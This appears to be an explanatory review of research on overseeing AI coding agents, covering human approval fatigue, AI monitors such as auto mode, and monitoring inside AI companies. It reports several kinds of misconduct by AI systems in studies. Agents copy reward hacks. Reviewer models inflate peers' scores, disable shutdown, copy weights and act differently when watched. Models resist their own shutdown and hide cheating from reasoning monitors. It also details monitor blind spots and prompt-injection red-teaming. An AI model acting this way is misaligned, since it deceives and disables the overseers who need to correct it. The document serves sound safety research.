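|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

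If either the tester or the monitor could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands. Adding the tester therefore raises the catch rate only from the monitor's 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small mainly because the testers caught few dangerous commands, and only slightly because they missed the same ones as the monitor. The correlation between the two sets of misses, as defined for pairs of AI monitors, is only about 0.09. Even with fully independent errors, the testers would have caught about 16 of the monitor's 116 misses, for a joint rate of 90.5%. A reviewer who independently caught half of the dangerous commands would have halved the number the monitor let through.

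The calculation also assumes that the person can block additional commands but can't allow one that the monitor has blocked. If the testers had made the final decision and had decided as they did in the experiment, the 800 commands that only the monitor caught would have run. But a warning from the monitor would probably have changed some of their answers.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

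Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and developers on a real project might be more careful. The experiment tested only whether people approved single commands, so it does not show how well they review plans or finished code. The catch rate also doesn't count safe commands wrongly refused, so someone who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is large. Even if developers with something at stake caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would miss more than half.

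### Approval in everyday use

In Anthropic's production data, which come from people working on their own projects, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since most commands are harmless.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% had bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people who approve repeatedly may do so out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, not because they have come to trust the agent.

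*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files, and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that gave too little information to judge the action's effect. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains.

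Anthropic also had an AI model check for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the AI monitor. These users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the result agrees with the experiment's, and the users had real work at stake.

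Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans, a far higher rate than for single requests. Many may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because they found a danger.

### Checking finished work

Some developers let an agent work undisturbed and then check the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 36 people who could program in Python. Each participant completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

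Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore cannot rely on reviewers to know when their review has failed. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

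Programming skill also helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps for the user. In the first of three studies, each with 12 people, ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to an online shopping cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed the log. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

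The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer. The study had 12 participants, so it could have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still a concern for designers, because users may like an interface that doesn't improve their performance.

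### When a person improves on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences are given as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23).

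The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
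| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference on average.

The experiments mostly used AI systems that are now old, but later trials with doctors had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials, published from 2024 to 2026. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In the third, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Doctors and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone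 in either of the last two trials.

These results are a reason to be careful about who makes the final decision in oversight. A person who can only add blocks to an AI monitor's cannot cause more bad actions to get through, although wrong blocks still waste time. Letting that person overrule the monitor's blocks may make the outcome worse, unless they have relevant information the monitor lacks, such as what the user meant by "clean up old branches".

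Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws that require it, and compared them with evidence on how people use such tools. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from algorithmic advice, frequently to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors. But Green found that most research showed people could not reliably do the oversight these policies assigned them. The policies could then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe and shifting the blame onto a low-level employee.

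Green concluded that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, not that governments should let algorithms decide alone. Green also wanted the public to review and approve the agency's case before it adopts the algorithm. It would be reasonable to demand the same kind of evidence from a company that counts a person clicking "approve" as a safeguard.

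### Loss of skill

Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A study by Budzyń and colleagues appeared to find a similar loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after.

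Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found cancer or an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. A later review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study.

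*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) then tested the idea prospectively in a Norwegian trial. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

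| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's figure was 0.69, which is below that interval. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths, but the Norwegian data make a loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely for the experienced doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also calls the evidence reassuring.

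Skill loss from AI is therefore possible but not established. These doctors still performed every examination themselves. A programmer who hands all the coding to an agent gives up much more practice, so the Norwegian result is less reassuring for programmers. In interviews that preceded the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant described becoming rusty at coding after generating everything with AI.

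### Remedies

Giving reviewers better information has produced some of the most promising results. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless until someone connects them with earlier steps. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. On its own, the request seems harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

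The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to one of four displays. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
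| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organising them better may have helped further, but the adjusted fall of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused about one in seven harmless ones. Reviewing with that display also took about twice as long as with the shortest description.

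These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, even with the shortest description. The tasks differed in many ways, but the volunteers probably did better partly because they only had to review, and half of what they saw was unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to a developer's normal day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. Such studies may therefore overestimate how much people catch at work.

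Another remedy is to ask people for fewer but larger decisions. Yan (2026) tested one version of this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action one by one. A second reviewed only the actions that an AI model referred to them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

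The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those who had help from the AI model. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions, and when prompted they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. A person had explicitly approved 90% of the unrequested actions that ran.

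The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the people in its group, who approved 46% of them. Not all of these approvals were failures of oversight, because users do not always object to actions they did not request. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since 84% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the approvals do show that a monitor's referral offers little protection if the person approves by habit.

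Approving a plan is another way to make fewer but larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that prompts for single commands usually show one line of raw code, while plans give people much more to judge. This may help explain why Anthropic's users reject plans so much more often. But a plan cannot show what the agent will do if a web page hijacks it halfway through. He and colleagues, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent to the right degree.

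People may also prefer to choose what they check. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure whether this caught more errors.

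Seeded errors are mistakes that an organisation plants in the work to keep reviewers alert. The consulting firm BCG recommends planting them occasionally and telling reviewers when they have missed one, but it offers no trial data. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling people afterwards that an error was a test may reduce that problem.

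The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives indirect evidence on whether such reminders work. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. Feedback or practice may have caused the rise. Alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade fast. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that occasional reminders would wear off quickly. Seeded errors are more clearly useful for measuring what reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment was in effect such a test, and any organisation could use the same method on its own reviewers.

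The evidence for training is also indirect. Skill in Python was associated with finding silent defects but experience with agents was not, which suggests that training in the underlying work is more useful than practice at using AI. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She added that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

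## Experiments on AI reviewers of AI

Auto mode, part of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is the monitor that caught 89% of dangerous commands in the company's comparison with human testers. By November 12, 2026, it was the default setting for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In tests by Anthropic and outside researchers, its miss rate has ranged from under 6% to 81%.

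### How auto mode reviews a command

Auto mode lets an agent read and search files without review. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect the edits later through version control, a record of saved changes. The monitor reviews all other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and the creation of helper agents. Many users have granted blanket permissions for convenience, such as one to run any Python script. Auto mode suspends these because they would let the commands most able to do damage skip review.

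The fast filter has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags a command, the model rereads the same material with an instruction to reason carefully before it decides. Only that last instruction changes, so the second reading can reuse most of the computation from the first.

Anthropic tried several versions of the monitor before choosing one that showed it only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When the monitor also saw the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages, it did worse on cases where an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. When the monitor saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen version has a drawback too, because if an agent cancels a computing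 job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

When one agent delegates a task to another, it is harder to judge whether the user consented to it. The helper gets its instructions from the first agent, so a task the user never wanted can look fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews everything the helper did before the results go back. A separate detector scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

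### Why the error rates differ so much

In March 2026 Anthropic published the 0.4% false alarm rate on its own staff's traffic and the 17% miss rate on 52 real cases of overstepping. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the miss rate was only 5.7%. Leaks are probably easier to judge, since sending passwords to an unknown address is suspicious whatever the user said.

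Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the monitor on cases where consent is hardest to judge. They wrote 128 software maintenance requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target, extent or risk of the work open. Agents responded with 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because the monitor doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. But it also did badly on the 160 actions it did review.

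| Test of auto mode | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions | not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,053 dangerous commands also shown to human testers | 11% | not measured |
| Ji and colleagues: 160 reviewed actions on ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |

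Balanced agreement combines the two kinds of error into one score. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) defines it as the average of the share of bad cases a reviewer catches and the share of good cases it lets through. A coin toss scores 50%. On the ambiguous tasks, auto mode blocked 29.7% of the actions that went too far and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, for a score of 49%, so its verdicts there contained almost no information about whether the user had authorised the action.

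Ji and colleagues point out that their workload differs fundamentally from Anthropic's and that their results don't contradict Anthropic's. How often auto mode fails in practice therefore depends on how often people give vague instructions for risky work. Those who set the rules can reduce such instructions, for instance by requiring users to name what they want deleted.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in material that an agent reads could hijack it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. This shows little about the monitor, because the average success rate was only 0.09% even with all permission checks off. The same evaluation is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, whose monitor cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%,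 though OpenAI has since released a newer version.

The wording of a test also affects how often agents misbehave. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks and counted how often it did more than the user had authorised. It never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do. When the researchers removed that statement from the same tasks, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. A test that states the limits can therefore make an agent look safer than it would be with a user who doesn't state them.

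Review of finished code is easier in one respect, because faults are common enough that false alarms don't swamp the true ones. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* counted 6,973 patches to Django, a framework for building websites, that had passed their tests. A separate set of verdicts rejected 1,162 of them, or 16.7%. If *w* is the share of incoming patches that are wrong, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* its false alarm rate, then

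share of accepted patches that are correct = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *wm*].

If *w* is 16.7%, a reviewer that misses 20% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of correct ones would reduce the share of accepted patches that are wrong from one in six to about one in 23. That is a large gain from a mediocre reviewer, provided its misses aren't concentrated on the most harmful patches.

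### Judges that favour models like themselves

In auto mode, one Claude model reviews another. The danger of shared blind spots depends on how similar two models' mistakes are, and simple agreement is a poor measure of this. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for accuracy:

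CAPA = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

*A* is the observed agreement, meaning the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over all the questions. *E* is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are equally accurate. For questions with *k* possible answers,

*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to pick the same wrong answer. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

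Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions with full confidence, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, with the same wrong answer on 8 of those 10. Then *A* is 0.78, *E* is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is about 0.37. If they had chosen different wrong answers on all ten, *A* would be 0.70 and CAPA only 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, would give 0.38 in both cases because it counts any two wrong answers as agreement. The difference matters for oversight because two reviewers who give different wrong answers at least show that something needs checking.

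Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves. They had nine models mark the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, using only their own knowledge to decide whether each answer was right. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

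The bias extended beyond each judge's own family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models with a higher CAPA. Better models also tend to resemble a good judge more, because both are often right, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks then fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for every judge. An organisation that avoids using a model to judge itself therefore removes only part of the bias.

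Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Harder questions didn't explain the trend, and it was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. All this evidence is correlational and comes from questions with fixed answers, and the models are now old. The high correlations that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found in 2026 between rival companies' models suggest that the problem persists, though forecasting also differs from reviewing commands.

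### Cheating that survives rejection

A monitor can reach the right verdict and still fail to contain the problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task as specified. Making the faulty test pass was therefore cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

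Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer decided what to accept and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the measures in the table above. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated.

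Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat. When told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. A rejected cheat doesn't give that permission, but it still shows agents a method that passes the test when honest code fails, which may be why rejection did so little to prevent cheating. When the record showed that an audit had reversed an acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

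Warnings from honest agents worked better, if they came in time. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had accepted it. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three further rounds, 30% of agents were cheating where the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings.

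Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with no teammates' work to consult. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those whose first record included an accepted cheat then cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

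Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This result doesn't extend to all Claude models, because Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid suggests that researchers test keeping rejected work out of the shared record, and operators could try this in the meantime with little effort.

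### Reviewers that protect other models

In Vaid's study, a rejection had no lasting consequence for the agent that had cheated. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study of what happens when an honest review would lead to another model's shutdown, led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers set up a fictional company in which one model graded another's performance or managed the files containing the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They did not instruct the reviewer to protect the other model.

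All seven models in the study sometimes protected another model, for example by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the records described good past cooperation with the other model. Reviewers protected cooperative peers more often, but they also sometimes protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Some reviewers graded accurately when they appeared to expect to be observed and falsified scores when they did not. A conference version of the research, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds an eighth model with similar behaviour.

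Unlike the rest, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. For oversight, an open refusal is much less dangerous than a false score, because the person in charge knows the review hasn't happened and can give the job to someone else.

In a separate experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* also found large differences between models. It gave four models shutdown decisions and classified their behaviour as strategic override, refusal on principle, or full compliance. Information about a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. With that information, GPT-4o resisted shutdown in 43% of cases, up from 1%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 83%, up from 2%.

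It is unclear how much of this would happen in ordinary use. Google DeepMind found that earlier results on self-preservation came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language, so that explanation doesn't cover these results. Her team also saw Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copy weights in software that companies use to run agents, though the scenario was still invented. The cause is unknown, but it could be role-playing, imitation of stories in the training data, or safety training that made the model's notion of harm too broad.

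Even without knowing the cause of the temptation, designers can reduce it by withholding information the review doesn't require, such as who wrote the work and what will happen if it fails. Auto mode already comes close to this, since its monitor rules on one command at a time and a block only makes the agent try another way. The risk is much greater when a model writes performance reports on other models and replacement is a known consequence.

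### Judging research that has no answer key

In the tests so far, the experimenters knew the right answers. Some oversight requires judgements where nobody knows the right answer, such as which line of safety research deserves money and time. If AI systems take over safety research, they or their reviewers will have to make such judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make them.

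The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to write research proposals and asked experienced AI safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were very confident. The team estimates that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

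The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. That is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the other models were even closer to chance. Two of them, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are among the strongest at carrying out long tasks, which suggests that a model can be good at doing the work without being good at choosing what work to do.

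There are reasons to interpret the gap cautiously. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model reasoned briefly and did not search the web. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research will succeed. Even so, the test does not support letting current models choose between safety plans unaided.

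### Reading the agent's reasoning

A command often looks the same whether the agent issued it by mistake or as part of a plan to cheat. The agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can show which, because models do much of their planning on hard tasks in writing. In 2025 research that Vaid describes, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor reading this text could detect cheating in coding tasks. They then used the monitor's verdicts in training to discourage cheating. Under strong pressure from that training, agents kept cheating, but their written reasoning no longer revealed it. Later work that Vaid cites found concealment even when training penalised only the final actions.

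Developers therefore have to choose whether to use a model's chain of thought for monitoring or for training. If a company trains a model on its monitor's alerts, the alerts may stop while the behaviour continues. Even without such training, a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its decision.

OpenAI also tests whether its models can evade monitors that read their reasoning. Most of these tests are adversarial, meaning that researchers instruct the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI concluded that its Astra-class models could do so under those conditions, but the tests are much weaker evidence of how often a model would do this without instructions. The same models were less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But a safeguard against misalignment has to work when the model's inclinations are bad, so the ability alone is a reason for concern.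 OpenAI says it needs ways to check models beyond reading their chain of thought.

The trend is unfavourable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's safety report for its November 2026 models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. Mowshowitz expects that monitoring the chain of thought will soon have little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

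Auto mode hides the reasoning from its monitor, so the monitor lacks the best available evidence of intent. Anthropic responds that a separate monitor can read the reasoning, but this helps only as long as the reasoning stays informative.

### Different developers, debate and outside attackers

The results on CAPA only partly support using a reviewer from another company to avoid shared blind spots, because models' mistakes grew more alike even between developers. It would be better to measure how far two models' mistakes overlap on the task in question and pick a pair with little overlap. The shutdown experiments also support testing models before choosing a reviewer, since models differed so much that an organisation could reject candidates that protect their peers.

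Goel and colleagues found some direct evidence that AI supervisors are more useful when their mistakes differ from those of the models they supervise. In 12 pairs of models, they trained the larger model on the smaller one's answers to 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less alike, even after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy. So a weaker overseer can still help, provided it knows things that the stronger model doesn't.

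Engels and colleagues staged debates in which greater ability helped the judges but not the debaters. This result makes debate attractive for oversight, but the method relies on one debater noticing the other's mistakes. If both debaters tend to miss the same mistakes, the judge won't hear about them. Goel and colleagues list how similarity between models affects debate as a subject for future work. Until someone measures this effect, debaters from the same model family are a doubtful choice.

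Among people, discussion does seem to help. In the work on TASTE, agreement between researchers rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards, and some of the disagreements had arisen because one person had misread a proposal. However, the 68% figure includes only judgements held with strong confidence, so the rise can't show the effect of discussion alone.

Attacks by outside testers have had the clearest measured effect on a working monitor. In mid-2026 Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, test its monitor, auto mode, by spending two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that worked, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.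 The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Across both sets the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes trade-offs that such repairs can't remove. A monitor that steps in as soon as an agent makes a risky change will block harmless work, while one that waits until the change is about to take effect has fewer chances to stop it. Giving the monitor more context helps it judge, but costs more and gives an attacker more places to hide instructions. Apollo plans to repeat its campaigns as companies release new monitors and as the models they watch become more dangerous.

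## AI monitors at work inside AI companies

Auto mode monitors agents that customers run. AI companies also have to monitor their own agents, where mistakes can do more damage because some of these agents run on unreleased models with wide access to the company's tools, computing power and internal systems. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published an account of this internal monitoring. All three companies use AI models to monitor other AI models and depend heavily on reading the chain of thought.

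### One suspicious action at OpenAI

OpenAI described its current monitoring system on October 29 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). If an agent being tested on its hacking skills contacts an outside server from a sandbox that should have no internet access, the action can pass through four layers of AI review before a person hears of it. As in auto mode, quick checks come first and closer ones later.

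The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the numbers passing through a model's network for patterns associated with misbehaviour. OpenAI sets them to catch as many cases as possible, even if that causes false alarms. It is still testing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer, according to the technology news site Diario TI (2026). The sample helps OpenAI estimate what the probes miss, but each missed action has only a 5% chance of further review.

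In the second layer, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. This monitor has the same context the agent had when acting, and it looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. In the example, it would see the command that contacted the server and any reason the agent gave for it.

If this reviewer flags the action, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the first agent's entire history, check the purpose of the test, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

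For sensitive work, including evaluations, the security investigator then compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and information from earlier incidents. This would help show whether the agent reached the server or only tried to, and it adds evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

The investigator then decides whether to alert a person. When OpenAI has turned on paging for that kind of work, a high-priority alert usually reaches members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, according to NDTV Profit.

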